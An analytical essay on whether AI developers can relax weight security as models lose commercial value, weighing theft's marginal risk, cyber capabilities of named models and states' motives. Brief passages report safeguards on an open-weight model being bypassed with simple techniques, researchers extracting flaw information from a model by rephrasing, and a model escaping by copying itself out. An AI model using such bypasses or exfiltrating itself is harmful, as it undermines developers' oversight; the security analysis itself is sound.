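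Old weights resemble both games and manufacturing processes in some ways. A model's sales fall quickly, as a game's do, but a rival can also use the old weights to train its own model by distillation. Algorithmic insights are closer to manufacturing processes, so a developer has reason to keep them secret after the model that first used them has left the market.

A long useful life does not guarantee good protection either, because a large project is hard to defend against a determined state. Ladish gives the example of the F-35 fighter, whose designs cost more than $50 billion to develop. The US government had strong reasons to guard the designs for years, but Chinese state hackers stole many of them by breaking into less secure contractors and working their way through the supply chain.

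The comparisons with games and factories also cover only the owner's losses. Pirating a game or copying a manufacturing process takes sales from the owner, but it doesn't normally give the copier a new way to attack other people.

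## Why danger does not fall at the same rate as price

A model's depreciation justifies a small security budget only if the loss to society from a theft is small or falls quickly. How fast that loss falls depends on what attackers could do without the stolen model and how well their targets can defend themselves.

### What a model earns, what it can do and what its theft adds

A model's earnings depend on its rivals, but its ability does not fall after training ends. It may even grow as people build better software around the model.

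The harm that a theft would add depends on what the thief could already do with other tools and on how well the targets are defended. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "societal adaptation" for reducing the harm expected when a given AI capability has spread to a given extent. For example, a bank that repairs its software reduces the harm a stolen model can do, even though the model is as capable as before.

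Customers and attackers need different substitutes for an old closed model. Customers can switch to a newer closed model, but an attacker who wants to avoid supervision needs an open-weight model with the same dangerous ability. A new closed model can therefore eliminate the old one's income without reducing the harm its theft would add.

Even an open-weight rival may reduce a closed model's price more than its danger. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the closed frontier in general ability when its weights came out. But Moonshot had removed hacking-related material from the model's training data and practice environments, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). If that worked, the model competes for closed models' customers but is a poor replacement for a stolen one if the user is a hacker. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was already weak at hacking.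 It scored 32.2% in the joint British and American hacking test, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

Falling prices can also increase the danger, since attackers pay for computing power too. AISI compared costs on short hacking tasks that both Claude Opus 4.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro solved every time. Opus cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek 28 cents, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus.

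### Three cases

An old closed model that nobody buys any more might still be able to help a novice make a biological weapon. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* quotes OpenAI's safety report on its Deep Research tool, which said that some of its tests showed OpenAI's models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. OpenAI has released many newer models since. If an old model can give such help, stealing it is as dangerous as it was on release day, unless attackers have since found the same help elsewhere or the authorities have made the necessary materials harder to get. A price of zero is not evidence that either has happened.

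Suppose that an open-weight model exactly matches a closed one, including in its dangerous abilities and in how easily users can remove its safeguards. The developer can no longer charge a premium for the closed model, and a thief gains almost nothing beyond what a free download provides. This case supports the depreciation argument, because the open release removes both the closed model's commercial advantage and most of the reason to guard its weights. Kimi K3 would not qualify, because the match has to include the dangerous abilities.

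Finally, a thief who has a model for only one month and uses it to look for flaws in widely used software still has the list of flaws when the month ends. Such flaws can survive for decades. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws, some about 40 years old, in 269 software projects.

The list loses value as defenders find and repair the same flaws. If they repaired 5% of the remaining flaws each month, 54% would still be open after a year, while only 12.5% of the model's profit would remain in the worked example, where profit halves every four months. If they repaired 20% a month, only 7% of the flaws would be left after a year, and the danger would have fallen faster than the profit. The two would fall at the same rate if defenders repaired about 16% a month. The flaws that lasted 40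 years did so before anyone had AI models to search for them, so past lifetimes probably overstate future ones. But a thief who enters a network through a flaw can stay there after the owner repairs the flaw, and needs only a few open flaws to do serious damage.

### Marginal risk

The harm that a stolen model adds beyond what attackers could already do is called its marginal risk. For a single attempted attack, it can be written as:

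marginal risk = (chance of success with the stolen model − chance with the best alternative) × damage

Suppose a successful attack would cause $100 billion in damage. An attacker has a 1% chance of success with existing tools and would have a 5% chance with a stolen closed model. Four open-weight models then come out, each slightly more capable than the last.

| Best tool anyone can get | Chance of success | Expected harm | Added by the latest release | Added by stealing the closed model |
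|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tools | 1% | $1 billion | | $4 billion |
| First open-weight model | 2% | $2 billion | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| Second | 3% | $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Third | 4% | $4 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Fourth | 5% | $5 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |

By the fourth release, stealing the closed model adds nothing to the expected harm, but only because attackers can now do the same damage without it. The expected harm without any theft has by then risen fivefold.

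The main objection to judging releases by their marginal risk is that together they multiply the danger, even though no single release looks reckless. The developer of each open-weight model can truthfully say that the model added only $1 billion to the expected harm, and can use the previous release as an excuse. The least cautious company also sets the baseline for everyone else. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

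How dangerous a release seems also depends on which models it is compared with. Moonshot said it aims not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, Moonshot could meet this aim and still publish a model much better at hacking than anything attackers can now download.

The objection is stronger against releasing models than against relaxing security for old ones. A company deciding whether to publish weights should consider the total danger that it and others are creating. Marginal risk is the right measure for deciding how much to spend on guarding a particular model, because the company cannot recall the open-weight models that already exist. But public benchmarks tend to overstate the capabilities of open-weight models, so a developer that relied on these benchmarks would underestimate the marginal risk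 and relax its protection too early.

### Why the leaders reach dangerous abilities first

Before an open-weight model can match a dangerous ability, somebody has to develop the ability. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this is usually one of the companies that spend the most on computing power. They describe a model's performance, p, as:

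p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here, i is the money a company invests in computing power for training, f_h gives the number of computing operations that money buys, and f_a gives the performance those operations produce. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a, so the same money buys more performance every year.

This has two effects. The access effect makes a given level of performance cheaper to reach. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets everyone, including the biggest spenders, reach a higher level for the same money.

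Suppose a dangerous ability appears once performance passes some threshold. The biggest spender passes that threshold first. Later a company with a moderate budget can afford to reach it, and eventually so can an individual. By then the biggest spender's models have improved further, and it may be discovering the next dangerous ability. Its lead can widen if it increases its spending faster than the others, as leading companies have done.

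The old model earns less as the leader and its rivals advance, but it is still capable enough to be dangerous. Theft also lets an attacker get its abilities without waiting for training costs to fall. If those costs fall fourfold a year, as Ord assumed, an ability that costs $100 million to reproduce today will cost $10 million in about 20 months and $10,000 in less than seven years. A thief with a $10 million budget who steals the model today gets that ability up to 20 months sooner, though the lead is shorter if someone publishes comparable weights first.

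Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible users the "critical period". During this time, the leading developer can use its better models for defence, for example to find software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. This defence depends on the developer staying ahead. If a task has a performance ceiling, beyond which improvement matters little in practice, followers eventually reach it too. The leader then loses its advantage in performance, although it may still be able to run many more copies of its model.

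In some fields, even a better model may not be enough to defend against a weaker one. A very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. Pilz and colleagues single out biotechnology as a field where attackers may have a large advantage, and want governments to have ways of restricting such abilities ready before they appear.

### A lead as time to prepare

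Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". It starts when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, and it ends when that ability is widely available. Governments and companies can use the time to train power grid operators, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and prepare vaccines.

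Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. Tracking the most advanced models means watching a few companies with enormous computing clusters, while preventing anyone from getting help making smallpox means controlling an ability that gets cheaper every year. She notes that a task can go from needing a world-class cluster to running on a powerful gaming chip in a couple of years. Restricting a capability permanently would therefore require watching more and more people, and would work less and less well.

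She therefore opposes trying to keep dangerous models out of everyone's hands indefinitely but supports limited measures to delay their spread. She also describes preventing China from stealing American frontier models as not so different from her own approach. The other way to lengthen the buffer is to recognise dangerous abilities earlier, for example by testing whether a model helps novices.

RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) uses supply and demand to make this argument. Each actor compares the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth acquiring, and their number further exceeds what the authorities are willing to tolerate. Enforcement becomes more expensive and, under some conditions, eventually unsustainable.

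For example, suppose 10 organisations would pay $100 million for a capability, another 90 would pay $10 million and another 900 would pay $1 million. If the cost starts at $100 million and falls fourfold a year, the authorities have 10 organisations to watch today, 100 in 20 months and 1,000 in 40 months. If each one costs the same to watch, the total cost grows tenfold every 20 months. Sytsma concludes that export controls and similar tools give the authorities limited time, and that enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly with the number of actors can extend it. The authorities should spend that time on the inputs that turn a capability into harm. Pilz and his co-authors give the example of laboratory equipment, which may remain scarce after the models have become common.

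Attackers can get a capability by stealing a model, and security makes theft harder. They will presumably take whichever route is easiest, so security stops mattering for a particular ability once a free model offers it. This partly supports the depreciation argument, because it means the need to guard a model against misuse eventually ends. But that need lasts until attackers can get the dangerous ability elsewhere, which may be long after the developer has replaced the model.

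The buffer can also fail. Toner warns that AI might advance so quickly that several threats arrive together, or that new techniques might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic deliberately created such a buffer. It judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release and instead gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. It also promised up to $100 million of free use under the programme. The model therefore had few ordinary customers when a theft would probably have added the most harm.

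Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that Claude Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reported that the model took over a whole simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts in AISI's first test. The network had no active defenders, so the test does not show that the model could do the same to a well-protected company.

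The partners found flaws quickly. By 22 May, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Human experts checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had repaired only 75. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic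 to slow down.

Anthropic pointed out that the count was early and probably missed some repairs. By convention, people who find a flaw give the software's maintainer 90 days before publishing it, and the programme was only about six weeks old. Still, anyone who had stolen the model in April could have looked for the same flaws while most of them were unrepaired. Even after a program is repaired, its users have to install the new version.

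On 2 June, Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access to Mythos Preview, including some in power, water and health care. It predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. A week later, Anthropic released a successor, Claude Mythos 5. Mythos Preview had been its most capable hacking model for about nine weeks.

An open-weight model came close to it sooner than the forecast might have suggested. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. It then released them under a licence that lets almost anyone use them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The first Glasswing partners therefore had a little under five months to prepare, and the organisations that joined in June had about three, roughly one 90-day disclosure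 period. Z.ai's two-week delay was about the average time it took to repair a serious flaw.

How near GLM-5.3 came depends on the task. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's results on two tests:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (making a program crash, given a description of its flaw) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (turning known flaws in web software into working attacks) | 54.4% | 78.0% |

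The tie on CyberGym means little, because Epoch AI suspects the leading models are already near the test's maximum score. ExploitBench still separates the models, and GLM-5.3 was well behind on it. In October the security company Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but it trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

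Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's remaining safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. An attacker who downloads GLM-5.3 therefore gets much of what a stolen copy of Mythos Preview would have offered. Since the end of August, stealing Mythos Preview would add much less harm than it would have in April, but it would still add some because the best attacks need a stronger model than GLM-5.3.

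The marginal risk from Mythos Preview did fall within months, as the depreciation argument holds, but by then the model was no longer Anthropic's leading product. Relaxing its protection when Mythos 5 appeared in June would have meant doing so more than two months before attackers could download anything close to Mythos Preview.

### The dispute over rival models in June

Even in the spring, some people doubted that Mythos Preview was exceptional. If rivals already had the same abilities, stealing the model would have added little harm.

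The question became urgent on 12 June, when the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic temporarily took both offline. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to reveal information about software flaws by rephrasing a question, and reported this to the White House. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any such trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability normal for any model that can write secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, added that taking the models offline would hurt defenders as well as attackers.

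Anthropic's reply argued from the marginal risk of the particular information the researchers had obtained. It did not show that GPT-5.5 could do everything Mythos could. Epoch AI, which reviewed the public evidence the day before the order, distinguished finding a flaw in a program from exploiting it, two skills that the debate often mixed up. Exploiting a flaw means working out how to use it to make the program do what the attacker wants.

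Mythos Preview was far better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws. The two had seemed equally good partly because some tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several older tests. On newer, harder tests, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners did much better than GPT-5.5.

Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was less clear. The security company AISLE said that some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, though recognising a flaw in code that somebody has already singled out may be easier than finding it in a whole program. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The large number of flaws that Anthropic's partners found could also reflect how much they spent on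 looking. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview improved on them mostly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

Later that month, OpenAI released a more capable version of its GPT-5.5-Cyber model, which beat Mythos 5 on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). This would have hurt Mythos 5's commercial position more than it reduced the harm that could come from its theft, because OpenAI could still supervise the users of its model.

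How much a thief would have gained from stolen weights therefore depends on what the thief wanted to do with them. A thief who wanted only to find flaws might have gained little over existing tools, while one who wanted working attacks would have gained a great deal in April and less after GLM-5.3 came out.

### The dispute over open weights in July

A month later the argument turned to open-weight models. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reported that Moonshot had unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July and planned to publish its weights within ten days. Some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies signed an open letter supporting open weights, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business.

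Dario Amodei replied in an Anthropic statement that the company had never called for such a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He argued that a ban would not stop misuse, because the people who plan attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and wanted even China to take part.

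He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access to AI, increase competition for some uses and give customers more control. He disagreed with its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely and wanted tests to settle the matter.

Both sides have some evidence. AISI says that some safety research needs access to a model's weights, and Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. But AISI warns that developers cannot withdraw open weights or monitor private copies. Amodei has a commercial interest in the question because Anthropic sells closed models, though he opposed the ban that would have protected the company from Chinese competition.

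If wide access did help defenders more than attackers, stealing a model would do less harm, and an open release might even reduce the total danger. This is more plausible for software than for biology. Companies can find and repair flaws with the same model that attackers use, and Mozilla repaired hundreds in a single release. In biology, Anthropic warns in its statement that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while preparing a defence would take years even in the best case. If a defence took three years, a five-month lead like the one Mythos Preview gave would cover less than a seventh of that time.

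## What a state gains from a model that leads for only a few months

A state can profit from a stolen model without attacking anyone. It could sell the copy, run it as a public service, or use it to speed up its own AI research. Some of these gains shrink when better or cheaper models come out, as the developer's income does. How fast the model loses value to the state depends on what it was stolen for.

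### Seven reasons to steal a model

Banerjee goes through seven possible motives in a list he describes as hastily written. Most of them weaken as other models improve, but not at the same speed:

| Motive | What would weaken it |
|---|---|
| Running the model as a public service | Cheaper models, including the developer's next one |
| Selling the weights to another state | Open-weight models that do nearly as well |
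| Publishing the weights out of conviction | Open-weight models that do nearly as well |
| Learning how the developer built the model | Other people discovering the same methods |
| Misuse without safeguards | An open-weight model with the same dangerous ability, or better defences |
| Early use of an unreleased model | Other models that help as much |
| Escape by a model that copies itself out | Nothing in the market |

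Banerjee argues that a state selling a stolen model could not match the developer's prices. He allows one exception, for a stolen model that is not yet on sale and offers better value than anything on the market. Even then, he expects the developer to release its best model and undercut the thief, unless company bureaucracy slows it down.

He thinks another state might pay more than $100 million for the weights, but he assumes only countries competing to build the most advanced AI would want them. China is the obvious candidate, and its own companies make most of the best open-weight models. A state that stole a model probably wouldn't publish it, since that would reveal the theft, though activist hackers might do so on principle.

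Weights usually reveal little about a developer's methods, but Banerjee points out that a thief might get trade secrets out of a model trained on the company's internal documents by asking it the right questions. A reader of his post doubted that current models contain such material, though some internal models do learn from private data. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) reports that Google's engineers use a coding assistant trained on the company's private data.

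Early use of an unreleased model is the motive for theft that a short commercial life weakens least. Banerjee imagines that OpenAI has a GPT-8 that makes its AI research five times as fast and that nobody outside the company can use. A state that stole it could speed up its own research fivefold, and he thinks this would make it much easier for a country that was behind to overtake. He thinks stealing the model might be worth much less if it did not speed up research.

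### Models that are not on sale

Delaney and Acharya, two AI policy researchers, argue that these internal models are what foreign governments most want. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that could win a gold medal in the leading mathematics competition for students, but did not plan to release it for months. A country that waits for each release before stealing the model will always be behind, so to catch up it has to steal a model that the developer is still testing.

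All of an unreleased model's commercial value is still to come, and a thief has no open-weight equivalent to use instead. Comparisons of public models also leave out unreleased ones, so they can understate how far behind a company is. If American developers kept their models for four months before release, a Chinese company seven months behind the public frontier, which is Epoch AI's average, would be eleven months behind the private one.

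Some models may never go on sale. Delaney and Acharya note that a company with an AI system that speeds up its research has good reason not to sell it to competitors. Safety is another reason to withhold a model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people at both were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. It also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

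A model that a developer never sells may still be its most valuable tool. But the depreciation argument counts only lost sales, and theft cannot reduce the sales of a model that is never sold, so a developer that followed the argument would spend nothing on guarding it.

### Anthropic's Model 2

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers a model of this kind, called Model 2, which the company had no plans to release. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models that it does not intend to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Its staff still used Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic called it a "noticeable improvement" on Claude Mythos 5 for many internal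 tasks, but a smaller advance than Mythos Preview had been in the spring.

Two measurements give different impressions of how far ahead it was. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, Model 2 scored about 1.5 points more than Mythos 5. The commentator Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, equates that with about a month of progress, though he suspects it is an underestimate. The other measurement, CoBench, tests whether a model can find the cause of research problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved:

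| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Anthropic's minimum for a model that could replace its research staff | 85% |

The test has 449 problems, according to *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. With that many problems, chance could easily produce the 4.5-point difference between the two Mythos models, but not the 12.5-point difference between Mythos 5 and Model 2. Model 2 was therefore probably much better at this kind of work. But the problems come from Anthropic's own projects, so a thief with different software and methods might benefit less.

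Anthropic judged that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace of progress, the point at which it expects to need stronger safeguards. It was less confident in this judgment than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

According to Zvi, Anthropic still protected its weights only at the third level of its safety scale, which does not cover attacks by states. He thinks the theft of Model 2 would be "extremely bad", but the evidence for that is mixed. A one-month lead in general ability would be worth little to a state. The larger lead on research problems could be worth a lot if it carried over to the state's own laboratories.

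### A four-month head start

A simple example shows how much a state might gain. All the numbers in it are assumptions. A rival is seven months behind the leader and steals a model that doubles the speed of its research. After four months, the rival can download an open-weight model that helps just as much, so the stolen copy gives it no further advantage. If the rival's research runs at s times its normal speed for t months, the extra progress is:

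months gained = (s − 1) × t

The rival gains (2 − 1) × 4, or four months, because it does eight months of research in four. If the leader has continued at its normal pace, the rival is now three months behind.

But the leader has the model too. If its research also runs at double speed, both companies make eight months of progress and the rival is still seven months behind. Without the theft it would have been eleven months behind, so the theft gains it four months but only keeps the gap from growing. With Banerjee's fivefold speed-up, the rival would make sixteen extra months of progress over four months, but a leader using the same model would too, so the rival still wouldn't overtake it.

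To overtake the developer, the rival must get more out of the model than the developer does. Delaney and Acharya think China could do this if it stole a model able to automate research and development, because it has better energy infrastructure and is willing to build on a large scale. They also say that export controls limit China's access to the chips needed for training, which makes stealing a finished model more attractive. But the same shortage would limit how many copies of the model China could run, and extra power stations would help only if it had chips to use the electricity.

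Less favourable assumptions reduce the four months considerably:

| Assumption changed | Research speed | Months of use | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 times | 4 | 4 |
| The rival needs a month to get the copy working | 2 times | 3 | 3 |
| The copy takes a quarter of the chips the rival needs for experiments | 1.5 times | 4 | 2 |
| The rival lacks the know-how to use the copy for half of its work | 1.33 times | 4 | 1.3 |
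| The rival's existing models already give it much of the speed-up | 1.2 times | 4 | 0.8 |

The row on chips assumes that progress is proportional to the number of chips left for experiments. If running the copy used half of them, the rival would gain nothing. The row on know-how assumes that half of the work takes half as long and the rest takes as long as usual, so the whole takes three-quarters as long.

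The last row is probably the most important. A stolen model helps a rival only to the extent that it is better than the models the rival already uses. If the stolen model made research 1.8 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the rival's existing models already made it 1.5 times as fast, the theft would speed up research by a factor of only 1.2. Anthropic estimated that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace of progress, which suggests that a factor of two was too high for any thief in the summer of 2026.

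The problems also combine. If the stolen model made research 1.5 times as fast but took a quarter of the rival's chips and a month to set up, the rival would gain less than two weeks.

The gain might not last either. A rival has less to copy as it nears the frontier, so it may fall back towards its usual distance behind the leader once the stolen model no longer leads.

### Running the copy and keeping it secret

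The cost of running a stolen model depends on how the thief uses it. Suppose 1,000 researchers each have it write 10 million tokens a day. At $25 per million tokens, the highest flagship price in the spring of 2026, four months of this would cost about $30 million, which a state could easily afford. But if teams of AI agents did most of the research and used a hundred times as many tokens, the bill would be $3 billion, not far below the $4 billion OpenAI spent serving all its users during GPT-5's four months in the lead. A shortage of chips therefore matters most for the heavily automated research that makes an internal model so attractive.

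The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* suggests that Chinese developers could get around the shortage by distilling a stolen model into smaller ones that need fewer chips. Distilling would use up part of a short lead, and the smaller models often lose some of the original's ability. It therefore suits a thief who wants cheap products better than one who wants the best possible research assistant.

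A thief could also use a stolen login and leave the developer to pay the running costs. Delaney and Acharya mention that in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Zvi says a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted use of Claude Mythos Preview. A stolen login would be a poor substitute for the weights if the thief were a state, because the developer could learn what the state was researching and cut off its access.

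The need for secrecy also limits what a state can do with the weights. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to respond in a recognisable way to a secret passphrase, then enter the phrase into any suspicious service to find out whether it was running the stolen model. A state that let only its own researchers use the copy would avoid this test. But the more laboratories and companies it shared the model with, the greater the chance that somebody would reveal the theft, which would damage its relations with other countries.

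A state might also have only one chance to steal a model. Banerjee expects a developer that discovers a theft to tighten its security, which would be a serious problem for a thief whose copy is useful for only four months. He would not be surprised if attackers got many chances anyway, because good security is hard. A developer that never notices the theft also has no particular reason to tighten its security.

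### When a top-priority operation is worth it

Even for research, a stolen model quickly becomes less valuable to the thief. Suppose the developer tests the model for three months before release, and an equally helpful open-weight model appears four months after release. The last column uses the profit figures from the earlier worked example.

| When the state gets the copy working | Months of research gained at double speed | Profit the developer has still to earn |
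|---|---|---|
| At the end of training | 7 | $2.9 billion |
| On release | 4 | $2.9 billion |
| Two months after release | 2 | $2.0 billion |
| Four months after release | 0 | $1.4 billion |

By this measure, a model loses value faster for the state than for its developer. Two months after release, the developer still has 70% of its profit to come, but the state can gain only half of what it could have gained on release day. Depreciation is therefore a good reason to expect states that want research help to be less interested in old models. It also gives those states a reason to steal the weights early, because the model is worth most to them before it has earned its developer anything.

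Even an early theft may not be worth its cost. RAND defines a top-priority operation as one that can cost up to $1 billion, and a standard operation as one that can cost up to $10 million. Suppose a state's AI companies spend $500 million a month on research, and the state values a month of progress at the same amount. A $1 billion operation would then have to gain the state two months to break even if success were certain, or four months if the chance of success were 50%. A gain of less than two weeks, worth about $190 million, would not justify a $1 billion operation, but it would justify a $10 million one with even a 6% chance of success.

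A state may value AI progress at far more than its cost. Anthropic's risk report, as Zvi quotes it, gives the example of an authoritarian regime whose lead in AI reinforces itself and grows into a major scientific and military advantage. Anthropic worries most about the case where AI automates AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. The report describes this as an effective increase in scale of a thousandfold to ten-billion-fold within a year. If growth were steady, even a thousandfold increase in a year would give a company four months ahead a tenfold advantage. A state that expected this to happen soon would have good reason to mount a top-priority operation to steal a model that led by only a few months, provided it had enough chips to use it.

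Without such a speed-up, a top-priority operation to steal a model makes sense only if the model is unreleased and much more useful than the state's own, or if the intruders can stay and steal its successors too. If the model has been on sale for several months, a state that wants it for research would usually do better to wait for an open-weight equivalent.

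## How developers and rules treat ageing models

If depreciation determines how developers secure their models, they will guard a model closely while most of its income is still to come, relax once rivals overtake it, and spend little on security over its whole life. In the earlier worked example, the developer's best security budget fell to zero after about 14 months.

### Giving old weights away

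A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up protecting them. Elon Musk's company xAI has done this with two older Grok models. In March 2024 it published Grok-1, about four months after launching it. This was the base model, without further training for any particular task, according to Engadget's *You can now download and tweak Grok 2.5 for yourself*. In August 2025 xAI published Grok 2.5, which was about a year old. Grok 3 had replaced it six months earlier.

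xAI's release of Grok 2 fits the depreciation argument, since the company gave the weights away once it had something better to sell. But xAI apparently still saw a risk that rivals would learn from the model. The licence forbids using it to develop or train other large models, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*, and commercial users must follow xAI's guidelines. xAI may also have had other reasons to publish the weights. Jiang's *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China* describes the release as part of a contest with Chinese companies over free models.

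xAI did not follow this pattern with Grok 3. Musk had promised to publish the model about six months after Grok 2.5, and he confirmed the plan in February 2026, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). About a year after the promise, xAI had still not published it, according to *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*. By then Grok 3 was about a year and a half old, much older than its predecessors were when xAI published them.

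OpenAI, by contrast, kept the weights of its flagships closed and published two models made for open use, called GPT-OSS, shortly before the Grok 2.5 release. A developer may keep old weights closed because the model still earns money, as GPT-4o did after GPT-5 appeared, or because the weights could help a rival or an attacker. Keeping them closed also costs very little if the developer already has secure storage. The decision therefore shows that the developer sees some reason not to publish the weights, but not how much it would pay to prevent their theft.

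### What companies disclose about new and old models

Public information about weight security mostly concerns models' capabilities rather than their age. The 2025 policies that AI Lab Watch read promised more protection for more capable models, and Anthropic's safety scale works similarly. Anthropic also protected Model 2, which it never planned to sell, so avoiding lost sales cannot be its only reason for guarding weights.

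There is some evidence that developers take extra care with new models. For example, Anthropic delayed a training run to allow for more security. But new models are usually also more capable, so a company would protect them more whether it was concerned about their commercial value or their misuse. To tell these motives apart, outsiders would need to see how a company changes a model's protection when its price falls but its dangerous abilities remain unmatched, and companies do not publish that information.

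Companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to the rules for advanced AI models, must give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model before selling it. The report describes the attackers the company wants to stop, its defences and how far those defences match outside guidance such as RAND's. The company has to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised this as a serious limit on public scrutiny.

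Regulators also get less information about a model as it ages. The Code requires an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, for a company's most capable models on the market. For older models, it requires an update only when something has seriously undermined the company's reasons for thinking the risks acceptable.

### Why low spending proves little

Available estimates put most companies around SL2 or SL3, which suggests that they spend little on stopping state attackers. But several explanations are consistent with this, and they differ mainly in what they imply will happen as a model ages.

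| Explanation for low spending | Expected protection as a model ages |
|---|---|
| The model soon loses its earning power | Falls with the remaining profit |
| Most of the harm from theft falls on other people | Low at every age |
| Stopping states costs too much | Low at every age, until better tools make it cheaper |
| Security slows research | Weakest for new models that researchers use every day |
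| Buyers cannot tell how secure a developer is | Low at every age, until outside audits make security visible |

If developers limit security mainly because it slows research, they might protect old models best, the opposite of what depreciation would lead us to expect. Hundreds of researchers may need to work with a new model, so strict controls on it would slow many of them down. Once the developer retires the model, almost nobody needs access, and the developer can keep the weights offline with little disruption.

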